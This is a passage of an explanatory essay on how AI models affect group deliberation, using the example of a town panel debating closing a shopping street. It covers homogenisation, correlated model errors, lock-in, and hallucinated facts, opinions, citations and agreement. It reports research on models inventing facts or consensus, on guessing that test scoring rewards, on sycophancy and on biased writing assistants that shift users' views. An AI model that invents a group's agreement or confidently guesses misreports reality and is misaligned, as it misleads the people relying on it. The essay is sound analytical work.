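A group can also publish several statements. Revel and Pénigaud describe a method called Generative Social Choice, which produces a fixed number of statements and guarantees one to any large enough subgroup that shares a view. If ten people publish two statements, a subgroup needs five members to be guaranteed one. If they publish three, four members are enough, so the panel's opponents of closure would get a statement. The group then has no single shared text, but that may not matter if the members are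 going to vote anyway.

Other remedies let members check how a statement represents them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the rankings that the machine predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes before the simulated vote. This would be easy to add and would let members see one of the steps that is now hidden from them.

Zaghouani would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. The software would look for similar wording, then remove a contribution and rewrite the clause to see whether it changed. If the sentence about buses vanished without the bus driver's comment, the comment was probably its source. The test could miss the sources of a point that two people had made, because removing either comment might not change the clause. In a group of ten, visible links could expose a member who had objected in confidence.

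Members could then challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Zaghouani suggests three challenges per person in each round, plus up to two more for people whose views have few supporters. Under this formula, someone who shares a view with 10 per cent of the group would get about one more challenge than someone who shares one with 70 per cent (4.8 versus 3.6). Members would have to explicitly approve the final text and could veto it. Zaghouani presents this as a design for others to test, so it is not yet known whether members would use their challenges or whether the statements would improve.

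## Homogenisation when many people consult the same models

Homogenisation is a loss of variety in views, arguments or wording across people who use the same or similar models. It can keep a view from arising at all, whereas a mediator can leave out a view that someone in the group already holds. If all ten members of the shopping-street panel ask one chatbot what closing a street does to trade, they may arrive with the same three arguments and the same figure before anyone has tried to persuade anyone else.

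### Wording, ideas, opinions and errors

Members' wording, ideas, opinions and errors can each become alike without the others doing so. Members may use the same phrases to make different points. They may have the same ideas about what matters, such as safer crossings and delivery times, but different opinions about closure. Supporters and opponents may also make the same error, such as overestimating the loss of trade because they all got the figure from one place.

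Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated wording from ideas in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of these programs need an arbitrary number to start a random process, and programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to 91.9 per cent by May 2026. The code's wording also became more alike in other ways, but the contestants' approaches to the problems showed no significant change.

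Burtch's explanation is that people tell an AI assistant which method to use and leave the routine parts to it, so variety survives in whatever they decide for themselves. But in contests where more of the code looked AI-written, approaches were also slightly more alike, though the increase was only about half as large as it was for wording. Kaggle also rewards contestants for doing something different, which a town panel does not. Still, shopkeepers' objections would probably stay more varied if they asked a chatbot to polish them than if they asked it what to object to.

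People who reach agreement through argument also end up with less varied views, but they can examine the reason. If all ten members of a group arrive with the same answer from one chatbot, their agreement gives that answer no further support. A rough test is whether they would have differed had they used different sources. Homogenisation can also occur without agreement, since both sides could be repeating stock arguments from one model.

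### From shared models to worse judgement

The worry about accuracy is roughly this:

1. Many people consult a few models.
2. Those models give similar answers.
3. People adopt the answers.
4. So people's errors become shared.
5. So groups judge worse than they would have without the models.

There is little dispute that a few models dominate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the number of major models at three to five, although developers have released thousands. But people shared sources before chatbots existed. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that retrieve their own earlier output, notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results produce a similar narrowing. A fair test would compare chatbot users with people who use a search engine and the local paper, rather than with people who each investigate the question alone.

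### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence for the second premise is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software scored the similarity of pairs of answers, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

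These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but noted that this only indicates the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison: pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above 0.70. Between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the original study's pairs in one of its tests. So some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

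Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their metaphors for time, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried to check this by collecting answers from people, but suspected that most of the answers they received came from language models. An earlier study by Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

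Evidence about metaphors may not apply to traffic policy. The closest evidence on political opinions comes from *DeliberationBench*, where six models from different companies moved users' views in much the same way.

### Shared mistakes

Similar answers do not harm accuracy when they are right, so it matters more whether models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies, so users may get less variety as models improve.

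A third is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who fail a question probably cluster on them too. But if models are meant to correct one another, matching errors are a problem whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how they can undermine a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not identify which model that was.

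Forecasting is closer to what the panel has to do when it estimates lost trade. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events that had since been settled, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. This probably overstates how alike the models were, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster always answered 30 per cent and another always answered 70, they would disagree on every question, yet their errors would have a correlation of 1. The multiple-choice results are therefore better evidence that models share mistakes.

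### What people take from the models

Experiments with writing assistants suggest that similar answers often influence the people who read them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant running on GPT-3 that researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, shifted towards that side.

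A later study of 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same with biased autocomplete on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published it in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. So the warnings that halved the effect of openly argumentative chatbots may not protect a panel member who drafts a submission with autocomplete.

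Researchers chose the bias of these assistants, and both studies measured opinions soon after the writing. Other experiments have found that AI help makes stories and ideas more alike across people, but *Technohybridism* (2026), which reviews them, notes that most covered a single session or a limited sample. Evidence from ordinary life is weaker. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts had moved towards what the models would predict, but this could be because they had moved towards the truth. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also took its later forecasts from early 2023, when few forecasters are likely to have relied on a chatbot.

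Researchers have also looked for convergence in online discussions, but some of what they found was a measurement error. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined that result and found that the similarity score mostly reflected the length of the comments. The same 20,000 comments scored as more alike when cut to 150 words than when cut to ten.

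Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed the original content but still reproduced 81 per cent of the supposed effect. On the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the same substitution reproduced all of an apparent convergence after ChatGPT. When they corrected for length, they found that conservative and liberal commenters on Reddit had moved closer to each other between 2019 and 2022, but had stopped converging before ChatGPT came out. Within each group, comments were somewhat more alike after 2022 than the previous two years' trend would predict, so the data do not rule out a small effect.

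The third premise therefore holds in experiments, but nobody has clearly shown it at the scale of a society. Sycophancy also reduces homogenisation, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody gives different answers to people with different views.

### Shared errors and the average

Suppose that 100 residents each estimate the percentage of trade the street would lose, and the council takes the average. Let s be the standard deviation of each person's error, and r the correlation between any two people's errors. If people are unbiased, meaning that they do not tend to guess too high or too low, the variance of the average of n estimates is

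s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula adds n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divides by n². The square root of the result is the typical error of the average.

With independent errors and s = 10, the variance is 100/100 = 1, so the average is typically off by 1.0 percentage point. If all the residents consult one chatbot that cuts each person's error to 2 but correlates the errors at 0.5, the variance becomes 4 × (1 + 99 × 0.5)/100 = 2.02. The average is then typically off by about 1.4 points, slightly more than before, even though each resident is much better informed. More residents would barely help, because the error of the average cannot fall below s√r, which is 1.41 here.

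*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), a study of groups whose members choose between decision aids, gives the general rule that a group becomes more accurate if variety falls by less than individual error. Both must be in squared units, because the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Without the chatbot, the group's squared error is typically 100 − 99 = 1. With the chatbot, it is 4 − 1.98 = 2.02, because individual error falls by 96 and variety by slightly more than 97.

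The table shows what happens under other assumptions. The chatbot has the same effect in every row.

| Group | Typical error without the chatbot | Typical error with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 people, independent errors | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 49 people, independent errors | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 people, independent errors | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 people, errors already correlated at 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 people who all tend to guess 3 points too high | 3.2 | 1.4 |

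A small group has too few people for their errors to cancel out, so it gains more from better individual estimates than it loses from reduced variety. With these numbers, the chatbot helps any group of fewer than 49 people, including the panel. It would also help the group of 100 if the correlation it created between their errors were below about 0.24.

The fourth row matters most, because real people are seldom independent. Spiro cites research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. In the example, a correlation of just over 0.01 among the unaided residents would be enough to make the two crowds equally accurate. So everybody can improve while the crowd gets worse only if people start out almost perfectly independent, which residents who read the same local paper are not.

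People are also biased. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) objects to purely statistical explanations of crowd accuracy because experiments find systematic errors. If residents tend to overestimate losses by 3 points, averaging their estimates does not remove that bias, so a chatbot that removed it would make the result much more accurate. A chatbot that introduced a 3-point bias would do similar damage, raising the typical error from 1.4 to 3.3. Models may also share people's biases. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters had been too optimistic on largely the same kinds of question as Spiro's models, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five categories.

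The last step of the argument therefore does not follow. Shared errors make a group less accurate only if they outweigh the improvement in its members' individual estimates, and for a panel of ten they usually would not. This balance changes across a country. If a thousand town panels used the same chatbot, each might estimate its own losses better, but they would tend to be wrong in the same direction, and no town could learn from another's mistake.

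The formula also applies only to numerical estimates. It cannot measure what the panel loses if the chatbot never mentions a six-month trial closure and nobody thinks of one. Nor can it measure error in judgments of how much a safer street is worth, because there is no correct figure. On such questions, losing ideas may be more serious than losing accuracy.

### Lock-in and knowledge collapse

So far people have consulted the models once. Over years, developers train new models on what people write, and people's writing reflects what earlier models told them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this loop as a group of one chatbot and N − 1 users who are trying to estimate an unknown quantity:

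1. Each user makes a new measurement, with some random error.
2. Each user reports their current belief, and how sure they are of it, to the chatbot.
3. The chatbot combines the reports, giving each a weight λ₁, and sends everyone the result.
4. Users combine this with their own measurements, giving the chatbot's answer a weight λ₂.

A weight of 1 means taking a report at its stated confidence, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it for a tenth of that. The users mistakenly treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own beliefs twice and report the inflated confidence to the chatbot, which returns it in later answers.

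Each round trip multiplies the old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add the same small amount each round, so the errors in the early measurements outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on a false value, and that it eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. A little more trust on either side would make the group permanently wrong, which the researchers call lock-in.

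This account shows clearly how careful people could end up confidently wrong, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the chatbot has no evidence of its own, whereas developers now train models partly on problems where a computer can check the answer. It also assumes that users never speak to each other, so they never find out that they all got the figure from the same place. Finally, it assumes that trust stays fixed. Qiu and colleagues accept that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, in which case a large N would not push the product above 1. Fact-checking would also weaken the loop. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model, by Collins and colleagues, in which people escape the trap if they work out an answer for themselves whenever a copied one fails. A town could work out its own answer by closing the street for six months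 and counting sales.

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of lock-in in 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the public WildChat dataset. Over about a year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, since other things may have changed on those dates. When they followed individual heavy users, the effect on their main measure was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

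Other models produce similar results through different mechanisms. In Peterson (2024), *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, people choose between costly research that can uncover unusual knowledge and a cheaper AI source that offers only common knowledge. Making the AI source 20 per cent cheaper left public belief 2.3 times further from the truth. This result assumes that each new generation takes what the last one knew as the full range of what there is to know. Without that assumption, rare knowledge still declines, but the loss does not keep getting worse. People can also prevent much of the loss if they quickly notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable.

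*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* attributes the harm to lost effort, because people who ask an AI instead of working something out for themselves don't add to what everyone knows. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that collapse is unlikely if curiosity, professional standards or institutional duties keep people working things out. A panel has some of this protection because its members have a duty to study the question.

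Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI system cannot reliably improve what people learn if it retrains too quickly on their current beliefs, but a slower one can. In their model, replacing several systems trained on local or specialised data with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. None of these models has been fitted to a real community, so they are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting what will happen.

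### Answering before asking

The easiest remedy is for members to write down their own views before consulting a chatbot. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers knew to be biased. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed. Committing to an answer first therefore gives only partial protection, although people may hold more firmly to a view about their own street than to one about strangers' faces.

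The written answers are useful even if members later abandon them. In the example with 100 independent residents, the average was off by 1.0 before they consulted the chatbot and 1.4 afterwards. Nearly all of the second error comes from the chatbot. If the chatbot's error is unrelated to the residents' own errors, one average will often be too high and the other too low, and the midpoint will typically be off by only 0.9. A council that kept both sets of estimates could use the midpoint, or treat a large gap between the averages as a reason to investigate.

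### Asking for opposed answers

Members could also ask one chatbot for several answers, or for the best case on each side. Schaeffer and colleagues tested reworded prompts, such as one asking a model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so rewording seems to spread answers more evenly over the ideas a model already offers. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that collections of AI texts add new content more slowly than human ones even when people vary the prompts.

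That could still help the panel, because a member who asks for unusual options is more likely to see a trial closure that appears in one answer out of twenty. Opposed answers would help less with factual errors, because the cases for and against closure can rest on the same wrong sales figure.

Another approach is to show users which answers are common. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tried this with 16 people, and ten of them said the study had changed how they thought about AI-generated content. One participant wanted to see the most frequent answers and start from them, which is the opposite of what the tool was for.

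### Whether different models are different enough

If the shopkeeper used Claude, the parent Gemini and the bus driver ChatGPT, the panel would still have fewer than three independent sources, because the models' errors are correlated. By the variance formula, the average of n advisers whose errors have correlation r is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging three advisers is as accurate as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and adding more advisers never makes the average more accurate than that of two independent ones.

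Correlation also makes unanimity weaker evidence that an answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers that were each right 70 per cent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2 this happened about once in 2,000, and at 0.5 about once in 70.

Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how much their errors differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared the errors of models that checked claims against fixed evidence. Google's Gemma model and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Adding a second checker helped most when its errors differed most from the first one's, but the experiment compared only six arrangements.

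Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models that answered by majority vote. Groups selected for variety gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100, compared with 15.4 for other groups that answered as many questions. The advantage almost disappeared when at least four of the five models had to agree before the group answered.

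Having several copies of one model debate each other is worse still. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, debate difficult questions for three rounds. In the worst case the copies adopted the majority's answer 85.5 per cent of the time, and debate was no more accurate than having each copy check its own work. Larger models might do better.

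People can still benefit from more than one AI adviser. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), three AI advisers improved people's decisions in most cases, whether or not the advisers agreed. When five advisers split almost evenly, people did no better than before they asked. A panel can at least see from a split that the question is open, which it would have missed with a single confident answer.

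A second model's opinion is therefore worth having, though the models are too similar for their answers to count as independent evidence. The panel knows to check something when the models disagree, but it learns less from their agreement than the number of models suggests. When they agree, it would learn more from a source whose errors are unrelated to theirs, such as the shopkeepers' own accounts or a measurement of the diversion.

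## Hallucinated facts, opinions and agreement

The shopkeepers' own accounts have an advantage over what a chatbot tells the panel because real people gave them. A chatbot can hallucinate, either by inventing a sales figure or by attributing to a shopkeeper a view that no shopkeeper holds.

### Lies, mistakes and loose wording

Lying requires an intention to deceive. If the council tells its chatbot to invent accident figures, the council is lying and using the chatbot as a tool. A chatbot can hallucinate without anyone intending to deceive. Hallucination also differs from the honest error of a resident who misremembers a traffic count, because the resident did once see a count. Some definitions of hallucination include mistakes that a chatbot copies from a newspaper article, because the resulting claims are false. Unlike an invented figure, a copied mistake has a source, and the panel can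 fix it by finding a better article.

In a record of what people said, whether output is faithful to its source matters more than whether it is true. Suppose the parent says that 9,000 cars a day use the street, but the real number is 6,000. A summary that reports 9,000 as the parent's figure is faithful, although the figure is wrong. A summary that attributes 6,000 to the parent misreports what the parent said, even though the figure is correct.

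Omission can erase minority views, but it adds nothing false. A loose paraphrase also tends to be less specific than the original. For example, "worried about buses" is vaguer than "the diversion is too narrow for buses", but still follows from it. A paraphrase becomes a hallucination when it contains a claim that does not follow from the original.

A group has to watch for three kinds of hallucination, and different people can check each one:

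- **An invented fact about the issue**, such as a trial closure in the next town that never took place. Anyone can check this against outside records.
- **An invented or altered opinion credited to a participant.** The summary might report that the bus driver would accept closure if deliveries ended by ten, when the driver had only described the diversion. The driver is the person best placed to object.
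- **Agreement reported where there was none**, such as "the panel accepted the case for closure". A member who disagrees can deny that it was unanimous, but cannot tell what the other nine think.

False agreement is peculiar because it can come true, if members who read it drop their objections.

Suppose the notes of a ten-member meeting record that "some members doubted the trade figures", and the summary reads "most members accepted the trade figures". The summary is a hallucination because it adds both a majority and an attitude that are not in the notes. "Some" could mean six members, and even if only three had doubts, the other seven may have said nothing about the figures. If the notes also recorded a vote of seven to three to accept the figures, the summary would be true, but it would still leave out the doubters.

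### Why models invent things

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text by finding patterns, but some facts follow no pattern. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling is regular, but nothing else about a person reveals their birthday. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

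Their proof uses a model that writes statements to judge them as well. The model is given an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones, and a statement counts as judged true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate in writing is then at least about twice its error rate in judging. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are realistic. A model that cannot distinguish real birthdays from false ones will misjudge about half the mix, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

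This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appeared once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The number of facts that appeared once matters because it indicates how many others did not appear at all. The takings of a shop on the panel's street probably appeared once or not at all.

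A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be useless at predicting text. Later training could teach a chatbot to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model can reliably answer 60 of them and has a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

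| Scoring | Score if it guesses the other 40 | Score if it says "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 70 | 60 |
| 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, 0 for "I don't know" | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, a model that makes 30 false claims beats one that makes none. Kalai and colleagues would instead tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A threshold of 75 per cent gives the penalty of 3 in the table. A model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main tests they compete on in this way, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the other tests.

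The argument also applies to chatbots that search the web, since guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing conclusive. However, it explains an invented sales figure better than an invented consensus, because a summariser is given the whole record. Kalai and colleagues do give one example of an error about supplied text. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. The claim "most members accepted" also depends on a count, so a panel could make its summariser list each member's position before writing "most", though a spelling example is weak evidence that this would work.

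### How often chatbots get civic facts wrong

Questions about voting are a reasonable stand-in for the factual questions a town panel might ask, because the answers are local, they change, and officials publish them. Several groups tested chatbots on such questions before the American midterm elections of November 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* covers ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on the voting rules in ten states.

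The most recent figures come from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the study's results for seven chatbots and AI search tools.

| Test | Date | Answers with errors |
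| --- | --- | --- |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | None |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% of answers on elections |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 6% inaccurate and 6% outdated, in English |
| Nonprofit's study, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | 13.9% inaccurate or outdated |

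Much of this range probably comes from differences in the questions and in what counted as an error. The second States United round covered only three states, and by then many of Google's answers were just lists of links, which leave little room for a false statement. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute. Their "inaccurate" answers include both invented deadlines and answers that presented a conditional outcome as automatic, so even their 6 per cent is not a pure hallucination rate. An outdated deadline was once correct, but it can still cause a voter to miss the real one. In the October study, 5.9 per cent of answers had errors that could mislead a voter in this way.

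Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. In the June test, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers in English 89 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 per cent. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, scored between 61 and 66 per cent. In October, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used the developers' interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the web version and found similar results.

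Across the six models in the June test, 71 per cent of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent in Spanish. Panel members who consult chatbots in different languages may therefore receive briefings of different quality.

The same models did much better with well-known falsehoods. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines, no model endorsed the claims more than 4 per cent of the time. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, because a famous rumour appears many times in the training text, often with its correction, while one county's deadline hardly appears at all. The training text is also unlikely to contain much about the panel's own street.

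A document can be unreliable even if each claim in it is unlikely to be wrong. If each of 20 claims in a briefing has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Chatbots told to persuade people with facts got considerably more than 5 per cent of their claims wrong.

### Invented references in policy documents

Chatbots can easily make up references, because these follow a strict pattern of author, title and journal. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte report for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which cited several nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official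 documents.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services had built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. According to Crosscheck, they appeared where the law required evidence and none was available. People also invent references, so a nonexistent study does not prove that a chatbot wrote the passage. Still, one would expect a system that has learned to answer even when it lacks information to invent citations in such places.

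When a chatbot attributes an invented study to a real researcher, it also misrepresents that researcher. Panel members who recognise the name may trust the false finding more.

Invented references may be getting rarer. According to a November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), they "may be a thing of the past". Software can also easily check whether a study exists. But a real reference may still not support the claim. States United cites an analysis commissioned by *The New York Times* in early 2026, in which Google's AI summaries linked to sources that did not support the summaries' claims. The error rate ranged from 37 to 56 per cent, depending on the model. These errors take longer to catch because somebody has to read the source.

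### Summarising and predicting votes on Polis

Claims about what a group thinks are easiest to check when its members have voted. On Polis, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. Goldberg and colleagues show an example page on which 76 per cent of the members of one opinion group who voted on a statement agreed with it.

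A summariser can easily drop the words "who voted". Suppose 25 people in a group of 100 voted on a statement and 19 of them agreed. Writing "three-quarters of the group agree" would invent an opinion for the 75 people who never voted.

In 2023, Christopher Small and others at the Computational Democracy Project worked with Anthropic on using language models to summarise Polis conversations. According to Goldberg and colleagues, this work showed that a rich summary of how different groups had voted depended heavily on how much text a model could take in at once. That limit matters less now, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave its models up to 1,000 opinions at a time. The paper also cites the Polis work for the risk that summaries will favour the majority, and longer inputs do not remove that risk.

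Most participants never vote on most statements, so some platforms predict the missing votes. Goldberg and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which a language model's predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 70 per cent chance of agreement, people agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Good calibration makes the predictions useful for estimating totals, but it does not show that they distinguish people who agree from people who disagree. If 70 per cent of all votes are in favour, a model that gives every person a 70 per cent chance of agreeing is perfectly calibrated but makes no distinction between them. Goldberg and colleagues want platforms to disclose which votes are predicted and researchers to work out margins of error for results that include them.

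Later evaluations of opinion summaries have mostly not tested for invented opinions. In the test of 18 summarisers, the human raters had not written the opinions being summarised, so if a model had invented a popular view, a rater who shared it might have scored the summary higher. The smaller model trained on their ratings has the same weakness. Coverage tests check whether each comment is represented in the summary, but to find invented opinions, a checker has to look for comments that support each sentence of the summary.

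### Opinions predicted for people who never gave them

A synthetic participant is designed to supply opinions that nobody expressed. These opinions are more like estimates than hallucinations if everyone knows they are synthetic and how accurate they tend to be. They become invented opinions once someone reports them as what the residents think.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes an experiment first published in 2024, with models that are now old. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and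 GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4 per cent of the time. Random guesses would have been right half the time.

Political parties also guess what the people they represent want, so the researchers compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing voters prefer everything in Lula's programme and conservatives everything in Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons.

The strongest argument for using such predictions is that they can make a small sample more representative of the full group. The researchers scored each policy by how often people chose it, and measured how well a sample's scores matched those of all 267 volunteers. The scores from a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, from a model trained on those 13,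 raised the figure to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. A council that can survey only 13 people might therefore learn more by adding predictions. But the experiment compared the results only with the choices of these volunteers, so it does not show that the method would recover the views of Brazilians in general.

All six models also predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one. Such uneven errors can lead a model with an accuracy rate between 70 and 80 per cent to report the wrong majority. Suppose that 40 of 100 residents support closing the street and 60 oppose it. A model that correctly predicts 36 of the supporters and 39 of the opponents is right 75 per cent of the time, but it counts the other 21 opponents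 as supporters and reports that 57 residents support closure.

### Simulated citizens in 2026

Newer models still misrepresent citizens' opinions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, play 640 Korean citizens and answer eight questions from national surveys. The models' results differed from the real survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. Where one demographic group favoured a position more than another in the real surveys, GPT-6-sol's citizens matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

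The simulated citizens were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two of them with the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real respondents matched in the same way. Longer biographies did not help. GPT-6-sol was 41 points from the surveys with no description of a person, 30 points with four demographic facts and 31 points with a full life story.

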